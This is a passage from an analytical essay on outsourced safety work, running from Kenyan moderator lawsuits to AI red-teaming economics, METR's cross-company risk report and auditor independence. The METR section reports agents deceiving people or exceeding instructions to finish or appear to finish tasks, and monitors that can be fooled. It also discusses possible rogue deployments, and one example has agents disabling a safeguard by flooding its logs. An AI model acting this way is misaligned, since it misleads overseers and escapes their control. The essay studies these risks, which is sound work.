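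The moderators had their biggest success on 2 June 2023, when Justice Byram Ongaya found that Meta was their principal employer and Sama was its agent. He reasoned that the jobs had not really disappeared, because Meta owned the work and still needed people to do it. He extended the moderators' contracts until the case was over and ordered Meta and Sama to provide proper medical and psychiatric care. Foxglove, a British nonprofit that supports the moderators, believed the finding was the first of its kind in the world. In *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation*, Foxglove argued that the finding, if confirmed at trial, could make platforms elsewhere legally responsible for moderators they had never formally hired.

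In his ruling, Ongaya also noted that Meta and Sama had not disclosed the terms of their relationship or how they shared their obligations to the moderators. Sama had mentioned another contractor that supposedly stood between it and Meta, but nobody had identified that company to the judge. He was therefore trying to decide who owed the moderators medical care without the documents most likely to show who did.

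His interim orders applied only until a full trial, and they proved hard to enforce. Mediation between Meta and the moderators in August 2023 failed, and the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the other side of stalling. The moderators then asked the court to hold Meta in contempt over unpaid wages, but Nderi refused in December. Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023) quotes his finding that Meta had not "deliberately and contemptuously" broken the order. He said the companies had taken steps that they believed were lawful.

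### What the appeal judges decided

On 20 September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal issued two judgments. In *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), it rejected Meta's attempts to be removed from both cases, but in *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), the same judges set aside everything Ongaya had ordered.

| Ruling by the labour court | What it decided | Result on appeal |
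|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2023, Gakeri | Meta remains a defendant in Motaung's case | Upheld |
| 20 April 2023, Nderi | The court can hear the dismissed moderators' claims against Meta | Upheld |
| 2 June 2023, Ongaya | Meta is the principal employer, and the moderators' contracts continue until the case ends | Set aside in full |

The appeal judges reached both results by the same reasoning. Whether Meta employed the moderators is a question of fact, they held, and a court can settle it only after hearing evidence at trial. Meta therefore could not escape the lawsuits simply by asserting that it was not the employer, and Ongaya could not find that it was the employer from written statements that nobody had cross-examined. The judges said that he had in effect written a final judgment at a preliminary stage, but they did not say that his answer was wrong.

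Many accounts leave out the second judgment. Computer Weekly's *Kenyan workers win High Court appeal to take Meta to trial* reports the jurisdiction ruling favourably and describes the 2023 order on medical care as a watershed victory, without mentioning that the appeal court had just cancelled that order. Nothias's 2026 overview repeats the "true employer" finding, which no longer has any legal force, and also doesn't mention the second judgment.

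The trial court has yet to settle the question. Meta and Sama signalled that they would go to Kenya's Supreme Court, and Nderi declined to pause the dismissal case in the meantime, according to Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook*. He was due to rule in both moderators' cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings without giving a new date, Capital News reported in *Kenya* (2026). Thirty former moderators have separately sued for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, summarises its complaint that workers have to pursue a contractor while the company that benefits from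 their work stays out of reach.

Moderators in the United States got money sooner. The NZ Herald reports that Facebook paid $52 million in 2020 to settle claims over the psychological harm the work had caused. The settlement compensated moderators but gave later courts no ruling on who was responsible.

The Nairobi centre also exposed Meta to a lawsuit over the posts themselves. Abrham Meareg's father, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, was shot dead outside his home in Ethiopia in November 2021, three weeks after the first Facebook post inciting people against him. Meareg, the legal adviser Fisseha Tekle and a Kenyan civil society group, the Katiba Institute, sued Meta in Kenya's High Court in December 2022, arguing that Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred during the war. Meta again objected that it was not registered in Kenya. The High Court ruled in 2025 that it could hear the case because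 Facebook was running a content review centre in Nairobi when the petition arrived. Sama operated that centre. Meta used Sama's role to argue that it was not the moderators' employer, but Sama's presence in Nairobi helped bring Meta before a Kenyan court. The case is still at a preliminary stage, with a hearing on new evidence listed for 12 November 2026.

### From removing posts to training AI

Sama also did safety work for OpenAI. Its workers in Kenya read and labelled passages of toxic text, which OpenAI used to build a filter for such material. They earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour, according to a 2023 TIME investigation cited by Computer Weekly. The job was close to Facebook moderation, but a moderator's mistake affects only one post. If labellers share a misunderstanding, the filter can learn it and repeat it for every user, and nobody who encounters the result can trace it back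 to the labellers.

The chain of companies can be long. A mapping project by the African Content Moderators Union and the Swiss nonprofit Personaldata.io, summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*, traced data work from 39 African countries to subcontractors based mostly in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, and from there to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung. A worker may not know who the final client is. Lemma and her colleagues said they learned only after training had begun that they would be working on Facebook.

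Sama still depended on Meta after it stopped moderating content. In April 2026 it announced 1,108 job cuts in Nairobi after trying and failing to keep a Meta contract, as Capital FM reported in *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The jobs were probably in data labelling, since Sama had given up content moderation three years earlier. This was another case of a vendor issuing redundancy notices because of a client's decision.

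Automation can reduce the number of moderators, and platforms tried it on a large scale in 2020, when the pandemic closed the vendors' offices. Facebook's software wrongly flagged posts by volunteers who were sewing masks for doctors and nurses. Current models are far more capable, so that episode is a weak guide to how they would perform. Automation makes it easier to tell who made a decision, since the platform chooses the software and sets its thresholds. Some of the human work moves earlier, to labeling the examples the software learns from.

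### What carries over to AI evaluation

Facebook's quality reviewers could tell whether a moderator had followed the company's policy, and a red team can tell whether a model breaks the developer's policy. Neither check will show that the policy itself allows something dangerous, unless someone asks the outside moderators or testers what they think of it and passes the answer on. AI evaluators who are allowed to choose their own tests are in a better position to find such flaws than moderators were.

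Given the Kenyan courts' difficulties, a developer and its evaluator could also take the simple precaution of publishing a short statement of each party's responsibilities before the work starts. Ongaya had no such document when he tried to work out who owed the moderators medical care. A statement like this might also have prevented the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular over their test environment's internet connection.

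Evaluators have much more bargaining power than moderators. Meta could replace Sama's entire moderation workforce within months, and confidentiality agreements kept the moderators from raising concerns publicly. Capable evaluators are scarce, often publish under their own names and can turn work down, as METR did with GPT-5.5. However, the people who label toxic text for AI developers have about as little bargaining power as Sama's moderators in Nairobi did.

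A platform can re-check a few thousand of the millions of moderation decisions its vendor makes each day and estimate how often the vendor is wrong. An AI safety evaluator, however, may deliver only one report on one model. If the report concludes that the model is safe and nothing bad happens, the evaluator may have been right or lucky, and there are too few comparable reports to tell which. Clients and the public therefore have to judge an evaluator largely by its methods, access and independence.

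For that reason, Barrett's remedy suits only part of the work. If a developer hired its labellers as employees, it would find it harder to disclaim responsibility for their training and health, and their warnings would reach it more directly. Hiring its outside evaluators would also bring them closer, but the developer would then be checking itself.

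## How contracting out weakens responsibility

A developer that uses outside evaluators has to get good work from them through a contract, and nobody can write down in advance everything that makes safety work good. A red-teaming contract can set the number of testers, the number of days and the definition of a successful attack, but it can't usefully require the testers to be curious or to drop their plan when the model does something odd.

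### Quality that a contract cannot specify

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) asks when a government should run a service such as a prison itself and when it should pay a private firm to do so. In their model, the manager of the service can put effort into improving quality or into cutting costs, and cutting costs lowers quality somewhat. The contract is too vague to require or forbid either. Client and manager can both see the change in quality, but neither could prove it in court.

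Contractors and employees differ in which changes they can make without approval. A contractor controls its own operation, so it can cut costs without asking anyone, keep all the savings and bear none of the loss in quality. To be paid for an improvement, it must negotiate with the client, and the model assumes they split the gain equally. An employee needs the employer's approval for both kinds of change and must share the gains from both. The employee's share is even smaller if the employer could carry out the idea with somebody else.

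Effort *e* on cost-cutting saves *c(e)* but destroys quality worth *b(e)*. The best level for everyone is where *c′(e) − b′(e)* = 1, which means that the last dollar of effort saves one dollar more than it destroys. The contractor ignores *b* and keeps cutting until *c′(e)* = 1, which is too far. Effort *i* on improvement produces a gain of *β(i)*, and the best level is where *β′(i)* = 1. The contractor gets only half the gain, so it stops too early, at *β′(i)* = 2, and an employee usually stops even earlier.

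Suppose a developer pays a vendor $3,000 for each distinct successful attack, up to 40 attacks, or $120,000. Skilled testers would need $100,000 worth of time to find that many. The vendor could instead spend $20,000 on a program that rewords known attacks until 40 of them count as distinct, which would cut its other costs to $50,000, for a total of $70,000. The developer would pay the same and receive 40 findings either way. But the testers would no longer come across new kinds of attack, a loss of, say, $40,000 to the developer and its users. The vendor's $30,000 gain would therefore leave the three parties $10,000 worse off overall.

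The same vendor could also spend $10,000 inventing a method of attack worth $24,000 to the developer. It would sell the method for half of that and make $2,000. For comparison, suppose an in-house tester receives a quarter of the net gain from any idea because the developer could partly replace them.

| Change | Vendor's gain | In-house tester's gain | Gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword known attacks | +$30,000 | −$17,500 | −$10,000 |
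| Invent a new method | +$2,000 | −$4,000 | +$14,000 |

The vendor makes both changes and the in-house tester makes neither, so hiring the vendor leaves the developer $4,000 better off. If the hidden loss were $45,000 instead of $40,000, the developer would do better to keep the work in-house, but the vendor's behavior, the invoice and the number of findings would all be the same. Without the cap of 40, the vendor would also have a reason to report one weakness as several.

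Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency Between Public and Private Firms*, tested this theory in Stockholm County, where patients are assigned to public or private ambulances almost at random. The private ambulances cost less and did better on response times, which their contracts covered. But their patients had a 1.4% higher risk of dying within three years, an outcome the contracts did not cover. That adds up to 420 more deaths a year. The companies appear to have saved money by employing lower-quality staff.

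By contrast, another Swedish study, *Privatization and quality* (Bergman, Johansson and colleagues, 2016), found that privatising care for the elderly between 1990 and 2009, together with the competition this brought, reduced mortality. This is compatible with the theory of Hart and colleagues, who expected contractors to do better where cutting costs does little harm, or where there is little to cut and employees have weak reasons to improve anything. They also expected competition to help if customers can judge quality and go elsewhere, which an elderly person's family may be able to do, unlike a patient waiting for an ambulance.

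Red teaming is closer to the ambulance case, because the people a missed attack would harm do not choose the red team, and most will never hear of it. The developer chooses on their behalf. The government in the basic model cares about the whole of society, but a developer bears only part of the harm from a missed attack. Moving the work in-house would therefore protect quality only as far as the developer wanted it protected.

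### Many hands in a chain of companies

When several vendors contribute to a model's safety, a failure may not be any one party's doing. Dennis Thompson (1980) examined this problem within governments in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He thought the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the group as a whole, both distorted the idea of responsibility. A minister may have had no part in a clerk's mistake, and if everyone is to blame, nobody has to explain anything. Thompson preferred to ask whether each person's act or omission helped cause the outcome (the causal criterion) and, if so, whether that person acted freely and knew enough about what they were doing (the volitional criterion).

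Contracting out weakens responsibility mostly by changing who knows what. A red team that never saw the plans for a model's release cannot fairly be blamed for failing to test them. The executive who approved the release can say, perhaps truthfully, that the red team raised no alarm. But the executive's ignorance is a weaker excuse than the red team's if the executive's company decided what the red team would see, because a developer that sets a narrow scope chooses some of the things it will not find out.

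Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, extended the many-hands problem from single organisations to chains of them. A typical chain might run from an app to another company's AI model to a third company's data centre. Usually no single company controls the whole chain, and each may know little about firms one or two steps away. A fault in one company's system can pass into the others' products before anybody notices it. Testing each part separately does not solve this, because the testers may have had different threats in mind. One vendor might test a filter against ordinary users while another tests the model on the assumption that the filter is working. Both reports would be accurate, but neither vendor would have tested what happens when a business customer turns the filter off.

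*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives further reasons why warnings are not passed down a chain of companies. It suggests that commercial confidentiality probably keeps companies from sharing what they know about risks. A supplier may also be unaware that it has created a risk, or the risk may appear only when several companies' technologies interact. The paper recommends allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. This resembles Thompson's approach, but applies it to companies and gives more weight to what a party could have prevented.

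People inside these chains often don't think preventing harm is their job. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but nearly always thought someone elsewhere in the chain should deal with it. One compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to make gun barrels. Another, who had assembled translation demonstrations from existing parts, did not take full responsibility for the underlying software. He expected the next engineer to know about bias and held the client who deployed the service ultimately responsible. A technical lead whose firm made virtual-reality software for defence clients was relieved that programme managers stood between him and the users.

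Widder and Nafus interpreted these remarks as statements of fact, not excuses. That makes the remarks more worrying, because a person who sincerely believes a problem belongs to someone else has no reason to mention it. The interviews are limited evidence about safety vendors, since the sample was small, came partly through the researchers' existing contacts, and covered AI engineering in general. Red teamers, whose job is to look for harm, may see their responsibility differently.

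Cobbe and colleagues describe chains with nobody in overall control, but a developer that contracts out safety work signs every contract, sees every report and decides on the release. Several companies may have contributed to a failure, but the developer was in a position to know what each was doing, so it is a reasonable first place to send questions. Responsibility is harder to trace when vendors hire subcontractors, or when other companies build products on the model and change its safeguards. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) points out that researchers have documented the relationships between firms in these chains relatively little, so outsiders may not even know which companies were involved.

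### Shifting the blame

Using an intermediary can change whom people blame, even when everyone can see who did what. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested this in *Shifting the Blame* with groups of four students in Zurich. The first player could divide 20 points equally, with five each, or unfairly, with nine each for the first and second players and one each for the other two. The first player could also let the second player, who would gain just as much from the unfair split, decide instead. One of the two remaining players could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

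First players who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When first players delegated and the second player chose the unfair split, the first player lost only 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96. Many first players seem to have expected this, since only 17% delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when somebody could. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, earning first players an average of 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

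Bartling and Fischbacher then varied the game to see when the blame would stay with the first player.

| Version of the game | First player's loss after choosing the unfair split | First player's loss after delegating, with an unfair result | Second player's loss after delegation, with an unfair result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate to the second player | 4.27 | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Same game, repeated for ten rounds | 3.43 | 0.86 | 3.09 |
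| Delegate to a die | 4.64 | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| First player can only be fair or delegate | Not possible | 1.53 | 2.85 |

Delegating to a die gave less protection, presumably because it is hard to be angry at a die. In the last version, first players could get the unfair split only by delegating, which should have made their motive more suspicious. The punishers were still lenient, and the small rise in punishment from 1.31 to 1.53 was not statistically significant. They did not punish delegators more heavily over the ten rounds, while the share of first players who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

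Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, found a smaller effect in a stricter comparison. The first player could divide $10 with a poorer player or sell the right to divide it to an intermediary. A fourth player could then reduce the first player's earnings but nobody else's. First players who kept the whole $10 lost $5.22 on average, while those who sold the right for $10 lost $4.30. The poorer player received nothing in either case, since an intermediary who paid $10 had nothing left to pass on. Only 36 of the 64 participants at least once punished direct selfishness more harshly than selfishness through an intermediary. In a variant that involved taking money, using an intermediary made no reliable difference to punishment.

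In three experiments reported in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when an agent decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

In Zurich, by contrast, delegation moved the punishment without making unfair results more common. When punishment was possible, 38% of first players chose the unfair split if they had to decide for themselves, and the unfair split occurred in 39% of groups if delegation was allowed. One likely reason the two sets of results differ is that Hamman's participants could rehire an agent who gave little away, while the Zurich players got a partner at random. Companies choose their vendors, so Hamman's experiments are probably the better guide to how delegation affects outcomes.

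It is hard to judge how much of this applies to companies. A point in the Zurich experiments was worth about $2.40, and the players were anonymous students who would never deal with each other again, whereas a developer has a brand to protect. The virtual-reality engineer whom Widder and Nafus interviewed was glad to be kept away from users, but he also worried that any flaw would look bad for his company. The punishers in the experiments knew who had made each choice, while a person harmed by an AI model may not know that a vendor exists until the developer mentions it. Courts also have rules about who pays, which may not match people's instincts about blame.

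Another difference is that the second player in Zurich made the decision, while an AI evaluator normally cannot stop a release. *Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary* tested a situation closer to the evaluator's. Even when delegating ruled out a fair outcome, people who acted selfishly through an intermediary received less punishment than those who did so directly, and the intermediary received more. This suggests that a developer could shift some blame onto an evaluator that had no say in the release.

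There is also a little evidence from outside the laboratory. Bartling and Fischbacher quote the McShane Group, a consultancy that rents out temporary executives to troubled companies. Its advertising promised that an interim manager could make the unpopular decisions and leave, so that the permanent successor would start "untainted by any residual negative feelings". Some companies, then, will pay for this service when a vendor openly offers it. The experiments support the claim that developers have a motive to blame their vendors and that some audiences will accept this. They don't show how large the effect would be after a real accident, when journalists and lawyers would be asking who knew what.

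### Losing the knowledge to judge a vendor's work

Hart and colleagues assume that the client can recognise good work, even if it couldn't prove its case to a judge. A developer that has contracted out its red teaming for several years may have lost that ability. In the example of the vendor that could invent a new method of attack worth $24,000, the developer would not pay $12,000 for the method if nobody there could tell it from a worthless one, so the vendor would have no reason to invent it. The vendor would still reword old attacks to save money. Hiring it would then leave everyone $10,000 worse off than keeping the work in-house, rather than $4,000 better off, as it would if the developer could recognise good work.

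A developer can lose its knowledge of how to test models without anyone deciding to give it up. It might hire a vendor because its own testers are busy. Those testers then move to other projects or leave, and new staff learn to manage the contract instead of attacking models. A few models later, the person writing the next contract has never broken a recent model's safeguards. They copy the old scope and compare bids by price, days and number of findings, which a vendor can most easily offer without doing good work. Dave Willner, by contrast, could rewrite Facebook's moderation rules because he had spent time removing posts himself.

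Widder and Nafus explain that software engineers divide large programs into modules and deliberately hide the workings of each one, so that colleagues can use it without understanding it. This saves a great deal of time with ordinary code, but a safety report is harder to use in this way, because an attack success rate means little to a reader who does not know how the testers measured it. Cobbe and colleagues describe a similar problem among customers of AI services, who leave much of the technology to others and may then struggle to work out where a fault arose and what they can do about it.

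Hart and colleagues note, only in a footnote, that an unmotivated politician may write bad contracts, choose inefficient suppliers, and fail to supervise them or enforce important terms. Contracting out then locks the government into those arrangements. This problem bears directly on safety contracts. Defenders of outsourcing conclude instead that the buyer should become more competent. The Research Institute of Industrial Economics' *Procure Better* project studies this question using a change in the requirements and expertise behind the bidding process for Stockholm's ambulances. If patients do better under the new contracts, some of the earlier fault lay with the buyer and not with private provision as such.

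For now, the largest AI developers do not seem to have lost this knowledge, since they still perform most of the evaluations cited in their system cards themselves. But their knowledge may be patchy. A team that is excellent at testing hacking ability may be unable to tell a careful biology evaluation from a superficial one. The risk of losing this knowledge is greater for a small company that builds on someone else's model and buys all its testing from outside. Developers keep it more easily when the vendor repeats or extends work they still do themselves.

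### What a developer has to keep

Contracting out can also make responsibility clearer. An internal red team may have no written scope, and a manager can quietly move its members to another project a month before a release. A vendor's contract states what the vendor must deliver and when. Stockholm's private ambulances did well on the response times their contracts covered, so written duties have an effect. A developer can also replace a vendor more easily than it can dismiss a department, and can sue the vendor for breach of contract.

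A developer's ability to hold a vendor to account by dismissing or suing it depends on keeping enough expertise in-house to judge the vendor's work. The developer cannot dismiss a vendor for poor work that it fails to recognise, and it will struggle to win a lawsuit over quality that it cannot prove. It can also just as easily threaten to dismiss a vendor for reporting bad news.

The developer should therefore name the person who decides whether to release each model, and that person should sign the reasons for the decision. They would then have to weigh reports from five vendors as evidence, and could not later present the release as the vendors' decision. The person must have the authority to delay the launch, because otherwise the developer has only moved the blame to a junior manager.

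That person needs staff who can challenge a vendor's results. Some of them should have attacked a recent model themselves and be able to re-run a sample of the vendor's tests, though they don't have to repeat the whole job. They should also be able to ask why the testers abandoned a promising line of attack, and understand the answer.

The developer's staff can judge a vendor's work better if they have the right to inspect it. A contract could entitle the developer to see the vendor's full logs, including failed attempts, along with the testers' qualifications, the hours they worked and the names of any subcontractors. In the example of the $120,000 contract, a competent reader of the logs could quickly discover that the 40 attacks were rewordings of old ones. The developer could then discuss the problem with the vendor and perhaps address it in the next contract. Vendors may object to revealing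 their methods or charge more for allowing inspection, which would reduce the savings from outsourcing.

The developer should have to answer each significant finding in writing by a fixed date, and explain why if it accepts the risk. Nobody who received the finding could then plausibly claim not to have known about it. The Belfer Center found that public answers to such findings are rare. A private answer would still impose discipline on the developer's own staff, but would help people outside the company only if a regulator, a court or a large customer could obtain it.

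## What shared specialists add, and what limits the gain

An outside evaluator that works for several developers can sometimes examine unreleased models from more than one of them, which a developer's own testers cannot do. It can also reuse expensive tests and compare companies with one another. But it holds several companies' secrets, and a mistake in its methods can affect all of its clients.

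### What several clients make possible

Some safety tests cost too much to build for one customer. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked for a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. If the test needed ten flaws, an evaluator could spend $500,000 to $1 million once and run it on four developers' models, whereas four developers building their own tests would each have to spend that much. Developers can also share experts. One developer may need an expert in pathogens for only a few weeks before each release, but several together can keep that expert busy all year.

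The nonprofit METR has tested AI models since March 2023, starting with GPT-4 and an early Claude. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the models METR has tested, up to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. They include the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without their developers' involvement. METR has also released Hawk, its software for running large-scale evaluations, for others to use.

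A single evaluator can give every model the same test, which developers often don't do. OpenAI's published scores covered only 477 of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while Anthropic used all 500 from Claude 4 onwards. However, GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's simulated hacking exercises when the surrounding software condensed its long history to keep what mattered for the task. A standard setup without that feature would treat every model the same but make GPT-5.5 look less dangerous than it is. An evaluator therefore needs two results for each model, one from a common setup for comparison and one from the setup in which that model performs best.

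Outside evaluators should also face less pressure to launch, since nobody at an evaluation firm misses a target if a model comes out a month late. But they are independent of the launch schedule only when their work doesn't have to end before a release, and the launch date usually sets their timetable too. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Some testers told Axios that they now get days where they used to get weeks.

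### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assessed what was happening inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. It was not tied to a model release. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how the companies were using them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission, and whether they would try.

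METR tested the agents on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. The agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

METR drew its evidence about motive from published incidents, others that the companies reported privately, and cheating in its own tests. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It also found that the companies' internal monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. Hands-on testing at one company,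 Anthropic, showed that a person could disable or fool the monitors.

METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

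Any of the four developers could have published such conclusions about its own agents, but it would have struggled to convince readers. They would have discounted the reassuring part, because a company has an interest in reporting that it could shut its agents down. They could have dismissed the alarming part as a defect in that company's training. The developer could not have shown that its competitors had the same problem, because it had no access to their internal models or unpublished incidents. METR had access to all four, so it could present the risk as common to the leading developers. Each company probably also found it easier to admit the problem when three others were doing so in the same document.

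To arrange this access, METR hired a law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), to help structure the project and negotiate the agreements. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public one, according to the summary reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The public therefore saw only part of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. The three main conclusions also apply to AI companies in general, so a customer could not use them to tell whether Google or Meta was safer.

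The findings quickly became outdated, as METR had predicted, and it ran a second assessment from August to October 2026. Periodic assessments, whether or not a new model is due, suit risks inside a company better than a test before each launch.

### What financial auditing suggests

Accounting firms have served competing clients for much longer than AI evaluators have, so researchers have had time to study whether specialists do better work. The evidence that they do is weaker than the case for pooled expertise would suggest. *Does Auditor Industry Specialization Improve Audit Quality?* (Minutti-Meza, 2013) compares companies whose auditors had a large share of the market in their industry with companies whose auditors did not. After matching the companies on size, industry and other characteristics, it finds no difference in the usual measures of audit quality and no consistent sign that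 specialists charged more. Matching matters because specialists may attract clients whose accounts were already better.

*Audit partner industry specialization and audit quality* examined individual auditors instead of firms, using Spanish listed companies from 2005 to 2013. It also found no significant effect, unlike most of the few earlier studies. Evidence from Taiwan is more favourable. *Can Auditor Expertise Contribute to Positive Contagion* (2020) linked specialist auditors to less earnings management (the use of accounting choices to shape reported profit) in 17,877 annual observations of listed companies. The link held even for clients outside the auditor's special industry. The researchers think specialists carry their skills across industries. But firms may also make their best auditors into specialists, in which case general ability would explain the result as well as industry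 knowledge.

Minutti-Meza cautions that his findings do not show that industry knowledge is unimportant, since market share is a poor measure of it. The findings are a reason not to judge an AI evaluator by its client list, because a firm that has tested models for every leading developer may be very good or may just have entered the market early.

Mergers in which both companies use the same auditor are closer to METR's position, because the auditor knows the private affairs of two companies with opposing interests. *Shared Auditors in Mergers and Acquisitions* (Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux and colleagues, 2014) examined American deals from 1985 to 2010. Buyers paid an average premium of 45.8% over the target's market value. When buyer and target shared an auditor, the premium was about 4.2 percentage points lower, or $36 million less on a deal of average size. In these deals, the target's shares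 returned 1.80 points less on the announcement than in other deals, and the buyer's returned 0.70 points more.

These effects were nearly twice as large when the same local office had audited both companies. Dhaliwal and colleagues consider this consistent with auditors passing on confidential information, perhaps in casual conversation, to benefit the larger client, which was more likely to keep paying them. This is an inference from prices, with no direct evidence of such conversations. The effect remained after adjusting for distance between the companies and for shared directors and advisers. It was weaker, but still present, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on auditor independence.

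Sharing an office also had a benefit. *Common Auditors in Mergers and Acquisitions* (Ai, Myers and Schmardebeck, 2020) found that buyers were less likely to misstate their accounts after a merger if the same office had audited both companies. It found no such improvement when two different offices of the same firm had done the audits. Auditors who worked near each other seem to have shared useful knowledge about the target and, apparently, its secrets too. An evaluation company that wants its staff to share lessons has to expect them to share clients' secrets as well.

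### What confidentiality keeps from travelling

METR has chosen to protect secrets, though this somewhat limits learning. Under METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), each unreleased model gets an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it may see its answers. They work in a secret copy of the code made for that evaluation. Even when two colleagues know which company is involved, they are supposed to call it the "playful-panda lab". Staff may not use private information to comment on developers, and the policy warns them that denying they have access to one model can reveal which others they have.

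METR can share its methods more freely than its findings. Most of its staff can use its tasks and software, and METR eventually publishes much of this work. For example, if an evaluator discovers that one developer's agents can switch off a safeguard by filling up its log files, it can add a test for overloaded logs and run it on the next client's system. But it can't tell that client which developer failed the test or how that developer fixed the problem. If only one company in the industry uses that kind of safeguard, even running the test elsewhere may reveal confidential information.

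Evaluators, like developers, have information they want to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) defines a mutual privacy problem as one in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. An evaluator may need to know how a model works to test it properly, while the developer may want to see the test questions to check a surprising score. The evaluator has good reason to refuse, because the developer could train its next model on the questions, which would make the test useless for other clients too.

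When something goes wrong, a vendor's discretion delays the public explanation more than the private warning to clients. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had reached the internet from Irregular's test environment, and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular notified OpenAI, another client with the same problem, just two days later, according to OpenAI (2026). But Irregular held back its own report until every affected customer had commented publicly. It now wants evaluators and developers to agree in advance on how to share evidence such as transcripts, which would avoid negotiations during an incident.

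### Too few evaluators, and attractive targets

METR lists five developers it has partnered with on risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with the UK AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Earlier that year, it was too busy to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly.

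The money will help METR hire, but a new researcher can't lead a difficult evaluation in the first month. Confidentiality makes the shortage of experienced staff worse, because the best person to solve a problem may be on another project and not allowed to see it. Money also doesn't remove the limits that developers set. Researchers told Axios that they often share one connection to a model with other testers and soon reach its usage cap.

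An evaluator trusted by several developers is also an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that spring. In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server whose login page had failed and was letting everyone in. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, the code that gives a program access to a model. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use a lot of computing and produce odd errors. Because the developer had given METR the credits for free, there was also no bill that would have revealed the theft and no spending limit on the key.

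The key gave access only to public models. In May, hackers who may have wanted access to more advanced models began a sustained attack on METR. They used AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database of unpublished results, which, through another mistake, included some sensitive model outputs. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. The hackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or taken private data.

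METR treated both incidents as near misses. It hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and planned to recruit a full-time security engineer. These steps are sensible, but their cost is fixed, and a small evaluator with one or two clients would struggle to afford it. Four developers that share an evaluator can split the cost of protecting it, but a thief who gets in may steal secrets from all four.

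### When developer and evaluator miss the same fault

A second check is most useful when the second checker doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply this idea from reliability engineering to AI auditing. Suppose that a developer misses a given fault with probability *pA* and an evaluator misses it with probability *pB*. If *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss it is:

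*pA·pB + ρ√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))*

The first term is the share of faults both parties would miss if their checks were independent. The second is the covariance, which is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. If each party misses 20% of faults, the first term is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and the square root is 0.16. A correlation of 0.5 therefore adds 0.08, for a total of 0.12. At a correlation of 1, the total is 0.20, the same as the developer's own miss rate, because the evaluator misses everything the developer misses.

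| Correlation between misses | Both miss the fault | Share of the developer's missed faults that the evaluator catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
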